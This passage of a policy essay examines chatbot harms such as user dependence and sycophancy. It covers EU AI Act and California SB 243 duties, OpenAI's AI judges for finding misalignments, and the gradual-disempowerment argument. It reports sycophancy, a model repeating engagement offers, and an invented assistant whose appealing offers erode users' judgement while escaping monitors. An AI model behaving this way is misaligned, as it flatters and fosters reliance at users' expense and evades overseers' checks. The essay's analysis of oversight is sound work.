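Companies are also starting to publish more themselves. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report for 2027. Regular figures would make trends easier to track, provided that OpenAI keeps its definitions stable or recalculates earlier figures when the definitions change.

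### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include harm to public health or to society as a whole. This definition is broad enough to cover a diffuse harm. The duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, and it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

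The voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and monitor their models after release. If they suspect that a model led to a death, they must report it within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The invented assistant would cause no such incident, so the monitoring duties would have little effect unless its maker identified the loss of judgement as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

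California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those that companies use only for tasks such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

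These reports will create a public series of figures, but the count could rise even if no more users are in distress. The law does not address measuring dependence. It lets people sue if a violation has injured them, but that does little against a diffuse harm because no single user can prove an injury.

Neither law gives independent researchers a right to chatbot usage data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this right covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of those services.

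### Whether companies can correct themselves

Researchers inside the companies have good reasons to think monitoring already works as a feedback loop. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to find conversations in which a user's mood got worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The AI judges received no list of faults to look for, and more capable judges did better. The judges' findings also matched known differences between GPT-4o and later models.

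One fault they found closely resembles the invented assistant's habit. ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer for eight turns in a row, until the user asked it to stop. No outside body could have found such a fault across millions of conversations as quickly, or restored an older version of GPT-4o within days of its replacement. Anthropic followed a similar process with sycophancy in relationship advice, and the rate halved in its next model.

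But the judges examined the repeated offers because someone had been annoyed by them. Users of the invented assistant like its offers, so their mood would not worsen and the search would probably miss their conversations. Sheahan reports that the judges also found some faults that users didn't seem to notice, but these too came from conversations in which the user's mood had worsened.

Critics can reply that OpenAI had enough signals in 2025. It had the March emails, the testers' doubts, the affective-use study and the classifiers, but it was slow to act on most of them. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these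 failures grow as systems become more capable. If the problem is a weak incentive to act, better monitoring inside the company won't fix it. Independent data would make a problem harder to ignore, and a duty to act would make delay costly, as it is for drug companies once a regulator orders a change. Anthropic itself writes that real oversight needs outside researchers who ask their own questions.

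Deciding what should trigger the duty is difficult. If a small rise in a warning sign were enough, companies would have to change their products whenever a classifier drifted. If the law required proof of harm, it would rarely apply to diffuse harms. A duty based on the chatbot's behaviour would be easier to enforce. For example, the law could require a company to publish how often each new model is sycophantic on a fixed set of conversations, and to delay the release if the model is clearly worse than the last one. This would have caught the April update, but it would miss behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

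*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the means to push back, and anyone who holds out is at a competitive disadvantage. Each step can look reasonable at the time. On this view, the time to decide and the time to reverse both grow as dependence grows. If every month of dependence adds half a month to the time needed to reverse it, waiting ten months for a clearer signal adds five months to the correction.

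There are small signs of this already. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its removal, and OpenAI now relies on AI judges to find faults in its AI. There is also evidence against it. OpenAI did eventually withdraw GPT-4o, experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after they stopped using an AI tool, and people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. But these cases concern individuals or a single product, and a hospital that has stopped training people to work without AI could not recover by switching the AI off for two weeks.

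The argument is hard to test because, if it is right, clear evidence will arrive too late to be useful. That is a reason to be cautious about both accepting and dismissing it. Some precautions make sense whether or not the argument is right, because taking them before anyone detects a harm makes the harm faster to reverse. For example, a company can keep an older model ready to restore, and a hospital can have its doctors do some of their work without AI.
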